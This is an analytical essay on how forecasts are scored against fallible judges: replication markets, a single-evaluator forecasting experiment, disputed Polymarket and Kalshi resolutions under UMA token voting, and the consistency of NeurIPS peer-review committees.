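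Later systems have done better, though not consistently. In a public competition run by the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated SCORE's replications, teams submitted automated forecasts in three rounds. Tyner (2026), in *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, compares each team's best model with a Brier score of 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. None of the 10 teams beat this in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third, which covered 41 claims about health behaviour. Choosing each team's best model after seeing the outcomes makes these results look somewhat better than they are.

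### What counts as a successful replication

Most replication markets pay if the new study finds an effect in the same direction as the original with a p-value below 0.05. This is easy to check, but researchers use many other criteria. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied 13 of them to SCORE's replications of 164 papers. Between 28.6% and 74.8% of the papers replicated, depending on the criterion, with 49.3% replicating by the usual one.

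This can happen with the median numbers from that study. Suppose the original study had 206 participants and found a correlation of 0.25, and the replication has 545 participants and finds a correlation of 0.10. The replication's p-value is about 0.02, so a contract under the usual rule pays out. Many Labs 2 had much larger samples and required a p-value below 0.0001, so the same result would be a failure under its rule. It would also be a failure under a rule that the original effect must lie within the replication's 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. If researchers instead combine the two studies, they get a correlation of about 0.14, which is clearly different from zero, and the finding counts as a success.

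A forecaster who gave this finding an 80% chance would get a Brier penalty of 0.04 under two of these rules and 0.64 under the other two. Forecasts from different projects are comparable only if the projects define success in the same way, so Gordon and colleagues' pooled accuracy figure combines forecasts of two slightly different outcomes.

Asking experts for their opinion instead of applying these rules made little difference in practice. When SCORE's researchers rated whether a replication had succeeded, their ratings correlated at 0.98 with the usual significance rule. Tyner and colleagues note that these raters had taken part in the project and that others might use different criteria. Experts' overall conclusion can also differ from the one that determines payment. Chandrashekar and colleagues say this happened with some of their 28 studies, because a replication often tested several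 results and the market covered only some of them.

### Why one failed replication doesn't settle the question

The simplest reason is bad luck. Replications in the first two projects in Gordon and colleagues' data had about a 90% chance (their statistical power) of detecting an effect of the size originally reported. But published effects tend to be too large, since journals prefer striking results. If the true effect is half the reported size, a replication with the same number of participants would detect it only about 37% of the time.

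The judge's chance of recognising a true finding (a in the first section) is then 0.37, not 0.9. The chance of approving a false one (b) is about 0.025, because the false positive rate is 5% and half of false positives go in the wrong direction. If a finding has a 50% chance of being true before the replication, a failed replication lowers that chance to 9% when a is 0.9, but only to 39% when a is 0.37.

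So the traders may have overestimated how many findings were true, or only how often a replication would detect a true effect. The 2018 project used larger samples, with 90% power to detect an effect half as large as the original. Its average market price was 63%, and 62% of the findings replicated. We would expect this if low power had caused the gap between prices and replication rates elsewhere, but 21 findings are too few to be confident, and the market was also too optimistic about Many Labs 2, which had very high power.

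A replication can also fail because it tested something different from the original. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used Barack Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about. A successful replication isn't conclusive either, because both studies might share a flawed measure that produces the same misleading result.

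The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a related worry when SCORE was recruiting traders. In *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), he objects to calling replications successes or failures at all, because a claim can be true even if a study provides no good evidence for it. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025) treat a replication as evidence that raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis. That seems like the right way to read a result, even though a contract has to pay one way or the other.

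### One evaluator and a history book

Replications are expensive, but their procedure is clear. For many other questions, the best available judge is a careful person with limited time. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an attempt to use forecasters to get more out of that person's time.

The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in popular books. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate favoured industrialisation more than continental Europe's did. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate of how likely it was to be true, as a range of probabilities with weights. Forecasters then predicted her estimate after about 45 minutes of research. This differs from reciprocal scoring because she did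 the research.

The organisers randomly chose eight of the ten claims for the expert to judge, and she spent six hours on them. The forecasters didn't know in advance which claims she would judge. Their pay depended on how much they improved on the group's combined forecast.

Nineteen forecasters came from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting and from related networks. Their average forecast scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to an event that happens. Van Nostrand's own first estimates scored about −4, as did a second group recruited from an online platform for paid tasks. That is roughly the score for giving 5% to such an event.

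The first group predicted her answers well, but the organisers estimated that its forecasts cost about 20% more per question than having her do the research, counting the value of everyone's time. They also measured how much closer the forecasts came to her final answers than her first estimates had. By this measure, the forecasters provided about 72% as much value per unit of cost as she did. The measure treats her final answers as correct, so the forecasters got credit for predicting any mistakes she made.

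The experiment had only eight judged claims and one judge, so it shows that this can work but not how well it usually would. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each question, so a smaller group might achieve most of it for much less money. However, the first person to answer was often one of the best forecasters, and picking those people in advance could be difficult.

### Judging a random sample

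Random sampling lets one judge provide incentives for far more questions than she could answer. Suppose there are 100 questions and she has time for 10. If the organiser draws the 10 at random after all the forecasts are in, each question has a 10% chance of counting. If the organiser then multiplies the payments by ten, a forecaster expects to earn the same from each question as if the judge answered all 100. A proper scoring rule stays proper, because multiplying every expected score by the same amount doesn't change which report is best.

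The questions to be judged have to be drawn at random, and forecasters must not be able to predict the draw. If the judge always chose the easy questions, forecasters would have no reason to work on the hard ones. If forecasters trade instead of stating probabilities, the organiser also has to cancel trades on questions that nobody judges.

Sampling makes payments depend more on luck. Suppose a forecaster's answers to 100 questions would earn $2 each on half of them and nothing on the rest. If the judge answered all 100, the forecaster would receive exactly $100. If the judge answered only ten and payments were ten times larger, the average would still be $100, but a typical result would be about $30 higher or lower. People who dislike risk may want more money to take part. If the organiser adds questions without raising the total prize, the expected reward for each question falls, and forecasters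 have less reason to research it.

Sampling also saves the judge's time more easily than it saves money. At the cost in the Van Nostrand experiment, forecasting 100 questions and judging 10 of them would cost as much as having her judge 130. Sampling makes sense if she doesn't have time to judge 100 questions at any price, or if forecasts become much cheaper. The organisers argue, correctly, that forecasts with 10% of the value of a judgement would still be worthwhile at 1% of the cost, but the experiment didn't come close to that.

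A random sample provides incentives and also shows how accurate the forecasts are on the questions nobody judged. SCORE is the closest thing to a large test of this, with 37 replications representing 3,000 papers, but those replications weren't a truly random sample. Tyner and colleagues chose papers at random, but could replicate only those for which they found a team with the time, money and expertise. Psychology made up 24% of the original papers and 35% of those with completed replications. If studies that are easy to repeat are also easier to forecast, the 73% accuracy figure could be too high for the other papers.

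Munafo and colleagues suggest sampling for research assessment too. Reviewers could fully assess a random subset of departments, and market forecasts could provide scores for the others. The 2014 exercise cost somewhere between £60 million and £250 million, so the savings could be large. But they don't recommend replacing the assessment, because universities would probably object to losing money over a forecast. Liverpool would have had good grounds to object, since the market forecast was 2.85, about the middle of the field, while the reviewers gave it 3.50, the second-highest score in the country.

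### What forecasters could know about the judge

Of the forecasters in these studies, traders in replication markets knew the most about how the outcome would be judged. They had the criterion for success, the planned sample size and usually a full analysis plan. For any effect size they thought plausible, they could calculate the chance that the replication would succeed. They were still uncertain about the effect itself, chance variation in the sample and whether the new study really tested the same claim. Replication is therefore an unusually favourable case for learning about the underlying quantity from forecasts of a verdict, because a and b can at least be estimated.

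Knowing how the organisers define success isn't enough to forecast a result. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes...*, ran markets on 22 new hypothesis tests from another DARPA programme and found little evidence that researchers could predict the results. Someone forecasting a new experiment has no original result and p-value to start from, as they would with a replication.

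The chemists knew the REF's grading scale and how reviewers had graded the same departments six years earlier, but not what most other departments had submitted or how the reviewers would weigh it. The 2008 scores were so useful because they reflected both the departments themselves and how reviewers had judged them. They would be much less useful if the reviewers changed their standards, and a market whose forecasts mostly match the previous results might not adjust in time.

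Knowing the evaluator matters more when there is only one. The first group of forecasters knew that Van Nostrand would decide and could read at least ten public posts in which she had evaluated other work. The paid online group didn't know who would judge the claims, which may partly explain why they did so badly. But they also had less time and less forecasting experience, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of knowing the judge.

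The forecasters could also influence her. Before doing her research, she read the sources and arguments they had posted, with their probabilities and overall opinions removed. This probably improved her research, but it also gave forecasters a way to make their own predictions come true by posting one-sided evidence. Traders in replication markets couldn't do this because their comments had no effect on the data.

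The organisers suggest that future studies ask forecasters for two numbers, one for what they expect the judge to conclude and one for what they believe themselves. Only the first can be checked against the judge's verdict, so forecasters have no financial reason to think hard about the second. But someone who predicts the judge well and still disagrees with her may know something she doesn't, so such disagreements would at least show the organisers which claims deserve another look.

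## Disputed outcomes in real-money markets

Unlike Van Nostrand, who had no money at stake in her answers, the people who decide a disputed Polymarket contract may hold a position in it. Most contracts on Polymarket and its main rival, Kalshi, settle without dispute, but the exceptions show how judges behave when millions of dollars depend on the meaning of a word.

### Who decides

A Polymarket contract comes with written rules that name a source and a deadline and cover some unusual cases. If the title and the rules differ, the rules apply. Once an outcome seems clear, someone proposes it to UMA and puts up a bond, typically $750. Anyone who disagrees can dispute the proposal by putting up an equal bond during a challenge period. If nobody does, the contract settles on the proposed outcome.

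In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) uses public blockchain records to reconstruct what happens after a challenge. In newer versions of Polymarket's software, the first challenge cancels the proposal and restarts the process. If somebody challenges the next proposal too, the holders of UMA's digital tokens vote. Depending on the version, the median time is 5 to 48 minutes from a restart to a new proposal, and about three to four days from the second challenge to settlement.

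Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it, and an answer needs 65% to win. Voters can choose yes, no, an even split or "too early", which pays nobody and leaves the question open. UMA fines people who vote with the minority and says this pushes voters toward the correct outcome.

Polymarket's own staff used to resolve disputes. According to a May 2026 investigation by The Wall Street Journal, the company started passing them to UMA in early 2022, as it settled allegations of rule violations brought by the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Leaving decisions to scattered token holders strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform outside US regulation. Polymarket has still overruled UMA on rare occasions.

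Kalshi decides disputed outcomes itself. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* rates this arrangement as protecting traders from both honest mistakes and manipulation, though it creates more work for the company. This rating assumes the company is competent and fair. Instead of relying on anonymous voters, Kalshi's traders have to trust the company that wrote the rules to decide which of its customers get paid.

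### How often people dispute an outcome

Nechepurenko found 1,604 disputes among 184,148 requests for an outcome up to November 30, 2025. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, report 2,358 disputed markets in one analysis and a larger number of disputes in a later snapshot of the same platform:

| Source | What it counts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nechepurenko, to November 2025 | Disputes | 1,604 | 0.87% of requests |
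| Jia and colleagues, analysis of disputed markets | Markets with at least one dispute | 2,358 | Under 1% of settled UMA markets |
| Jia and colleagues, to September 1, 2026 | Disputes | 4,334 | 0.19% of 2,340,129 requests |

The counts differ partly because a single contract can go through several requests and disputes. Of the 1,582 disputes that Nechepurenko found on newer versions of the software, 1,403 led to a restart, 176 went on to the voting stage, and three were unfinished. The datasets also end at different times, and the platform grew substantially in between. If the first and last rows count disputes in the same way, Polymarket added about 2,700 disputes and 2.2 million requests in nine months, so disputes rose in number but fell as a share of requests.

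Much of the catalogue consists of routine contracts. Jia and colleagues classify 357,359 markets as sports and 243,242 as cryptocurrency, compared with 46,883 as politics. Sports prices can be very good forecasts. For 1,136 basketball games in the 2026 season, Jia and colleagues compared pre-game prices with results from a separate sports database. On average, prices differed from the share of games that teams won by only 2.7 percentage points. A final score needs almost no interpretation, though, so this result is weak evidence of how accurate prices are for contracts that do.

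The overall dispute rate can hide a much higher rate among contracts with vague terms. Suppose a platform lists 99,000 routine contracts, of which 0.1% end in a dispute, and 1,000 contracts with vague terms, of which 10% do. The overall rate is about 0.2%, the figure Polymarket's spokeswoman gave the Journal for the share of contracts that trigger UMA votes, but someone buying one of the vague contracts faces fifty times that risk. The rate also counts small and large bets equally. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that a $345 million contract on peace with Iran was stuck in June 2026 because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent".

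A disputed market can still end with the right outcome. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended in "too early", usually a sign that somebody had proposed an outcome before the rules allowed one. A wrong outcome can also go undisputed, because a trader with $100 at stake has little reason to risk a $750 bond on how strangers will read an unclear rule.

People disputed 2.6% of first proposals on version 2 of Polymarket's software and 0.26% on version 4. Version 4 can restrict who may propose an outcome, which may have prevented careless proposals. But the mix of contracts also changed, so the software may explain only part of the drop.

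### Changing the explanation during trading

Platforms often try to prevent disputes by clarifying their rules. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications by the creators of Polymarket contracts. Polymarket's documentation says clarifications shouldn't change a question's basic intent. When Polymarket sets up a contract, it also creates a request for an outcome. Of the clarifications Nechepurenko could match to a request, 83% came after the request but before anyone had proposed an outcome, so people could already have bought contracts by the time they learned what the rules meant.

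A clarification sharply moved prices in a Kalshi market on Venezuela's leadership. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Kalshi asked who would "officially" lead the country on June 1. For months, most traders favoured Delcy Rodríguez, the interim president. On April 15, Kalshi announced that Maduro, who was in jail in New York, would win if the contracts expired that day, because Venezuelan state institutions still recognised him as the constitutional president. Maduro contracts surged and Rodríguez contracts crashed, although nothing in Venezuela had changed.

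Mint reports that one trader had announced a "serious mispricing opportunity" on Kalshi's public forum a month earlier, then asked a Kalshi employee about the wording the next day. Kalshi says traders can't profit from such questions because they can't predict what a clarification will say. But a trader only needs the odds to be favourable. If a contract costs 10 cents and a trader thinks there is a 20% chance of a favourable clarification, buying it and asking the question is a good bet. This trader had studied the judge rather than Venezuela, and an unreliable judge makes that kind of research profitable.

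### A bitcoin sale disclosed one day late

Another clarification decided a contract on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. On June 1 the company disclosed that it had sold some during the previous week. Polymarket keeps trading open while an outcome is in dispute, so Hunter Guo, a student in London, was able to buy thousands of yes contracts that morning. Polymarket then clarified that news of the sale had to come out by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on May 31. The yes contracts lost their value within seconds. According to Mint, 1,838 accounts had bet a total of $3.8 million on yes, and Guo lost $35,000.

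Strategy itself had announced the bitcoin sale, so the facts were not in real doubt. People disagreed about whether the deadline applied to the sale or to the evidence for it. Guo pointed out that the rule required Strategy to have sold bitcoin by May 31, not that the sale be publicly known by then. Experienced traders replied that Polymarket had refused to consider late information before, and that contracts might never fully settle if it accepted such information.

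The experienced traders are right that a contract needs a cutoff for evidence, but that cutoff can come later than the deadline for the event. Polymarket could have allowed a week for disclosures and said so before anyone traded. The rules should have stated the cutoff, because the precedent was known mainly to regular users. Suspicion in this case fell on the platform more than on UMA's voters, and traders sued Polymarket in July.

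A cutoff like this changes what the price means. Suppose a company reports its sales every Monday, and a four-week contract ends on a Sunday. The company has a 40% chance of making a sale in that time, and the first sale is equally likely to come in any of the four weeks. A first sale in the last week is reported a day too late to count, so the contract is worth 30 cents. In the notation of the first section, a is 0.75 and b is zero. A trader with the same forecast of the company's sales who expects late evidence to count would pay 40 cents.

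### A suit and a halftime show

In June 2025 Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers. A Polymarket contract would settle as yes if he was photographed or filmed in a suit between May 22 and the end of June, based on a consensus of credible reporting. Trading in the contract passed $200 million. Many news organisations called the outfit a suit, but the contract settled as no in July.

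Everyone had seen the same photographs, so the dispute was about wording. "Suit" could mean any matching jacket and trousers or only a conventional business suit, and "consensus" could mean most news organisations or nearly all of them. Losing traders accused large UMA holders of voting for their own positions. The verdict alone can't prove this, because an honest voter with a strict definition of a suit would also have voted no. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* treats this contract and the one on Strategy as ambiguous, so there may have been no single correct outcome.

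Kalshi and Polymarket both had contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl halftime show on February 8, 2026. She appeared on stage and danced during Bad Bunny's show, but she didn't have a song of her own. According to press reports, Polymarket's contract paid yes. Kalshi called the outcome ambiguous and paid holders the last price before it paused trading, about 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no.

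Again, nobody disputed what was on the recording, and Kalshi had no vote that anyone could corrupt. Someone who had paid 26 cents for a yes contract on each platform made 74 cents on one and nothing on the other. This shows that the price of such a contract depends heavily on who will interpret the word "perform", though it isn't a clean test of how two judges read the same text, because each platform wrote its own rules.

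Kalshi's decision also turned an ordinary contract into a self-resolving one after the fact. Traders had bet on whether she would perform, but Kalshi paid them according to the contract's final price. That is a reasonable compromise once a rule has failed, and it means the company doesn't have to choose a winner. If traders came to expect it, however, they would have a reason to push up the price of a doubtful contract just before a trading halt.

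### A mineral deal that hadn't happened

In March 2025 Polymarket had a contract, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed resolving the contract as yes, and UMA's voters accepted that outcome after a challenge. Traders who had read the evidence correctly lost money, as described in the first section. According to press reports, the price rose from about 9 cents to a dollar between March 24 and 25. The two governments signed an agreement on April 30, a month after the deadline.

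This verdict is hard to explain by either the facts or the wording. The negotiations were public, and even a generous reading of "agree" requires an agreement. Traders claimed that a single holder had cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the vote. Polymarket called the situation unprecedented but refused refunds.

Even if the traders were right about the holder, a quarter of the vote is far short of 65%. Many other voters must have chosen yes, either because they believed it was correct or expected it to win. A wrong verdict is good evidence that the system failed, but it doesn't show why people voted as they did. James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation.

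### Voters with money at stake

UMA token holders can vote on contracts they own. The Journal compared UMA's votes with trading records over the previous year and linked at least 60% of active voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes.

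These figures probably understate both problems, because the Journal could count only stakes it could link to a voter, and one person can control several wallets. But the figures measure opportunities to influence results, not actual influence. A dispute can be among the 300 because one voter had a small bet on it, even if that vote had no effect on the result. A stronger test of influence would compare how voters with and without a stake voted on the same disputes.

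Fry said the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money and wanted someone to blame. Polymarket's spokeswoman said that UMA spreads authority across a transparent framework instead of giving it to a single decision maker. That fairly describes who may vote, but it doesn't address the finding that ten wallets usually hold most of the votes. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's founder, had acknowledged in March that the process was "messy".

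One voter, known as Scout, defended the conflicts of interest. He sat on the voting committee of UMA.rocks, a service that pools people's tokens, until it fired him in April 2026 over allegations of earlier market manipulation. He denied the allegations. Scout told the Journal that he routinely bet on contracts while voting on them. He argued that traders have a reason to research a dispute properly, while voters with no stake spend five minutes on it at most.

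Scout is probably right that traders work harder. However, somebody who already owns yes contracts has a reason to look for arguments for yes, and somebody who hasn't bet yet can profit by working out which side the voters will favour. Polymarket could benefit from traders' research by letting them submit evidence but not vote, though anonymous wallets would make this rule hard to enforce.

### When following the majority pays better than the truth

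UMA penalizes voters who side with the minority, which is a version of paying people for agreement. Suppose a voter would lose L dollars for voting with the minority, and thinks yes will win with probability s. Voting yes costs her (1 − s)L on average and voting no costs her sL, so she does better by voting yes whenever s is above one half, even if she is certain that the right answer is no. If the penalty is $10 and s is 0.8, a yes vote costs her $2 on average and a no vote costs her $8.

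If the evidence is clear, the honest vote is also the safe one, as Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams argued for self-resolving markets. But a voter facing a vague rule has to look for other signs of how the majority will vote. Voters debate disputes on the chat platform Discord, where prominent token holders can share their views. UMA.rocks cast 8% of the votes in recent disputes, and some traders treat it as a guide to the result.

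A large majority is therefore weak evidence that a verdict was correct. In one case the Journal describes, Garrick Wilhelm, a trader, bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government, and token holders decided, with 87% of the vote, that this covered Hezbollah. They may have found that reading convincing, but they could have voted the same way if most of them had only expected it to win.

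Owning the contract adds another incentive. Suppose the voter's yes contracts would pay G dollars, and her vote has a probability d of changing the result. She gains by voting yes if

dG > (1 − 2s)L.

If s is only 0.1 and the penalty is $10, voting yes instead of no costs her an extra $8 on average. If her vote has a 1% chance of changing the result, holding $800 of contracts offsets that cost. With $5,000 of contracts, the same vote gains her $50 on average before the penalty. A small holder's vote almost never changes the result, so the penalty matters more than the contracts, but for someone with one of the ten largest wallets, the contracts could easily matter more. Concentrated votes and conflicts of interest are therefore much more serious together than either would be alone.

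### When buying votes pays

A trader can also buy voting tokens to control a verdict. Once the truth is clear, contracts on the losing side cost almost nothing. Somebody who buys a million of them at 3 cents pays $30,000 and makes $970,000 if the vote goes the wrong way. If all the tokens in the vote are worth $20 million, buying 65% of them costs $13 million. If UMA confiscated those tokens afterwards, the attacker would lose far more than the contracts earned.

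But UMA penalises voters in the minority, and a successful attacker is in the majority. The attacker keeps the tokens and loses only the cost of buying and reselling them. If that cost is 5% of the tokens' value, or $650,000, the attacker makes $320,000. At 10%, the attacker loses $330,000. UMA's main protection is therefore the chance that a corrupt verdict would damage confidence and lower the price of its tokens. The size of that drop doesn't depend on how much the attacker could win from a particular contract, and the attacker's loss doesn't compensate the traders who were cheated.

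An attacker may not need to buy all 65% either. One who already holds tokens can buy fewer, and voters who want to avoid the penalty will follow anyone they expect to win. A holder with a quarter of the votes might therefore have influenced the mineral verdict, although this doesn't show that one did.

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* checks how often a market was large enough to justify an attack. Of 3,029 challenged markets from before June 2026, 24 had more money at stake than the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. This comparison overstates the attacker's gain by counting all the money in the market, since an attacker would rarely own the entire winning side. It also counts the full value of the tokens as a cost, though an attacker wouldn't normally lose all of it. The number of vulnerable markets could therefore be higher or lower than 24.

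The paper proposes letting anyone who posts a bond appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate tokens from people who voted for a false outcome. Voters would also be rewarded for checking the evidence. In simulations where checking cost voters $1 each on average, rewards of about $120 or less were enough for 99% of the markets with enough tokens behind them. That seems affordable beside a $750 bond. But the design works only if there is a correct answer for the reviewer to find, so it could have helped with the mineral deal but not with the dispute over Zelensky's suit.

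### What the price measures before a vote

People keep trading after a dispute begins. Jia and colleagues found 2,347 markets with trades in the following 24 hours. The median market had its first trade after the dispute within about an hour, and trading was busiest around the seventh hour. By then the event is often over, and only the verdict is still uncertain.

Once everybody knows that the underlying claim is true, q equals 1 in the first section's formula and the price is simply a, the chance that the judge says yes. After the company's announcement, a price of 30 cents on the Strategy contract would have meant a 30% chance that the sale would count. It would not have measured the chance that Strategy had sold bitcoin. For a suit, there may be no separate fact for q to describe, because people can agree about every detail of the clothes and still disagree about whether they are a suit.

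The price can still be a very good forecast of the verdict, because some traders are also voters and know how they will vote. The price could also influence the verdict, because a voter who wants to avoid the minority penalty may treat a high yes price as a sign that yes will win. Someone who owns both tokens and contracts could then gain by buying more contracts, since this would raise the price and make a favourable vote more likely.

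Researchers who score prices against Polymarket's official outcomes give traders credit for predicting these verdicts. Jia and colleagues use such outcomes to test ten ways of forecasting how a market will resolve. The latest market price had the best Brier score, at 0.16, but the test covered only 18 markets, too few for a reliable ranking. Using the official outcome instead of checking the event independently makes little difference on ordinary contracts but can matter a great deal on disputed ones. For example, a trader who bought yes just before the mineral verdict would look like an excellent forecaster when scored against the official outcome.

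### New rules in 2026

In October 2026 Polymarket began testing a new version of its software that can take outcomes from UMA, from the data service Chainlink or from other sources. According to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026), the company tentatively planned to use the new version for all new markets from November 2. A data feed can settle a contract on the price of bitcoin without a vote, but not one that depends on a judgement about what counts as a performance. Language models might make some of these judgements if they turn out to be consistent enough.

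In June 2026 the CFTC proposed rules that listed "settlement ambiguity" as a possible reason to prohibit a contract, according to Mint. On December 4 it approved a final rule, first proposed in June, on when event contracts are against the public interest. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) describes limits on contracts related to terrorism, assassination, war and gaming, which take effect after 60 days. In the same week, the CFTC proposed a separate rule to protect traders from fraud and dishonest markets.

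The final rule limits contracts by subject, not by how clearly they are written. It might still remove some of the most troublesome contracts, since those on ceasefires and peace deals often lead to disputes about wording. Contracts on whether a president wore a suit or a singer performed fall outside the rule's four subjects, however vague their terms are.

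## How consistently judges decide the same case

Researchers can measure how consistently judges decide questions that have no answer to look up, such as whether Zelensky's outfit was a suit. They can give a case to two judges who don't confer, and the degree to which the verdicts match is called inter-rater reliability. Less often, they ask one judge to decide the same case twice. In *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, pathologists from ten US states diagnosed the same skin samples on two occasions at least eight months apart, when they were unlikely to remember their first answers.

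### Agreement corrected for chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two judges agree, but it can look impressive when one answer is much more common than the other. Two judges who each reject 90% of cases at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Judges who always agree have a kappa of 1, and judges who agree only as often as chance predicts have a kappa of 0.

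NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested its own reviewers in 2014. That year's programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe how they randomly chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions and sent each to two separate committees. For the 166 papers that completed the process, the verdicts were:

| | Committee 2 accepted | Committee 2 rejected | Total |
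|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepted | 22 | 21 | 43 |
| Committee 1 rejected | 22 | 101 | 123 |
| Total | 44 | 122 | 166 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74.1%. If they had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, both would have accepted 6.9% and both would have rejected 54.5%, for a chance agreement of 61.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.741 − 0.613)/(1 − 0.613), or 0.33. By the conventional labels used in *Can Dermoscopy Be Used to Predict if a Melanoma Is In Situ*, this is "fair" agreement, and anything above 0.8 is "almost perfect".

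Higher agreement can come with a lower kappa. In *Towards a New Standard*, a study of breast cancer surgery, two pathologists agreed 97.3% of the time on whether tissue contained a tumour, with a kappa of 0.94. They agreed 98.6% of the time on whether the specimen was suitable for assessment, but kappa was only 0.65, probably because nearly every specimen was suitable.

Kappa also depends on the cases. Take two judges who make independent mistakes with the first section's error rates, a = 0.8 and b = 0.1. Their kappa is

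(a − b)² × q(1 − q)/(p(1 − p)),

where q is again the share of claims that are true and p the share that a judge approves. If half of the claims are true, the judges agree on 75% of them and kappa is 0.49. If only 5% are true, they agree on 81%, but kappa falls to 0.20. So a kappa measured on ordinary claims may be too high for unlikely ones. And if both judges reversed every verdict, kappa would stay the same, so it can't show whether they are right.

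### The NeurIPS experiments

Before Cortes and Lawrence announced their results, users of the forecasting site SciCast predicted how often the committees would disagree. The median forecast was about 30%, close to the actual 25.9%. Many researchers were still surprised that each committee had rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes a larger repeat of the experiment, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran in 2021 as programme chairs. They assigned twice the usual number of reviewers to a random 10% of papers, then split the reviewers at random between two copies of each paper. The reviewers didn't know about the duplicates.

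| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The conference had grown more than fivefold, yet its decisions were about as consistent as before. In 2021, authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the figures count these as agreed rejections. Without them, kappa is 0.31. On the other hand, some authors replied only to the committee that had given them better scores, which may have increased disagreement.

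The committees were much less consistent in choosing papers to highlight with talks. One chose 29 and the other 25, with three in common. They still agreed on about 95% of all papers, because both passed over most papers, but kappa was 0.08.

Many of the disagreements concerned borderline papers. The disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% if we count as agreements the cases where a committee said its decision could easily have gone the other way. Sometimes, though, one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. That kind of disagreement has a right answer, which may not be true of disagreements about whether a borderline paper is interesting enough.

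In 24 cases, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. An organiser who saw only one of the committees would have had no sign that the decision was in doubt.

### How well anyone could forecast such a judge

The committees' disagreement rate also limits how accurate a forecast of their verdict can be. Suppose a share s of the committees NeurIPS could have assigned would accept a paper. A forecaster who knows s, but not who will review the paper, should forecast s and expect a Brier penalty of s(1 − s). Two randomly chosen committees would disagree with probability 2s(1 − s). The best possible average penalty is therefore half the disagreement rate, or about 0.115 in 2021.

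A forecaster who knew nothing about the papers and always forecast the acceptance rate of 22.7% would expect a penalty of 0.176. Perfect knowledge of every paper would remove only about a third of that penalty, and doing better would require knowing something about the particular reviewers. A score of 0.12 on these verdicts would therefore be excellent, although it might look mediocre beside scores on questions with clear answers.

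Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the median author gave their paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, nearly three times the actual rate. Authors may be too fond of their work, or know too little about how reviewers will see it, even though they know the work itself well.

A more consistent committee would not necessarily be a better one. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting whichever papers had the most references. They used later citations as an outside measure of quality and found that reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations for accepted papers (0.05) and a correlation of 0.22 for the rejected papers they could trace. Citations are a poor measure of whether a paper is sound, and a correlation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are similar. But the results suggest that reviewers were better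 at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones.

### What a panel adds

A panel can be much more accurate than its members if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is independently right 80% of the time. On a panel of three, all the judges are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five judges, it is right 94.2% of the time.

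Now suppose the judges share a source of error. Out of 100 questions, 16 have misleading evidence that fools everybody. On the other 84, each judge makes an average of four mistakes, independently of the others. Each judge still gets 80 questions right, but the panel gains much less:

| Judges | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
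| 3 | 89.6% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 83.9% |

The panel can't get more than 84 questions right, however many judges join it. The shared mistakes also make the judges look more reliable, because any two of them agree on 92% of questions, compared with 68% when their mistakes are independent.

The same thing happens when judges give scores. If n judges have independent random errors with variance v, and all of them also score too high by an amount c, the expected squared error of their average is

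c² + v/n.

Suppose c is 5 points and v is 100. One judge has an expected squared error of 125. Averaging four judges reduces it to 50, and averaging 100 reduces it to 26, but no number of judges can bring it below 25.

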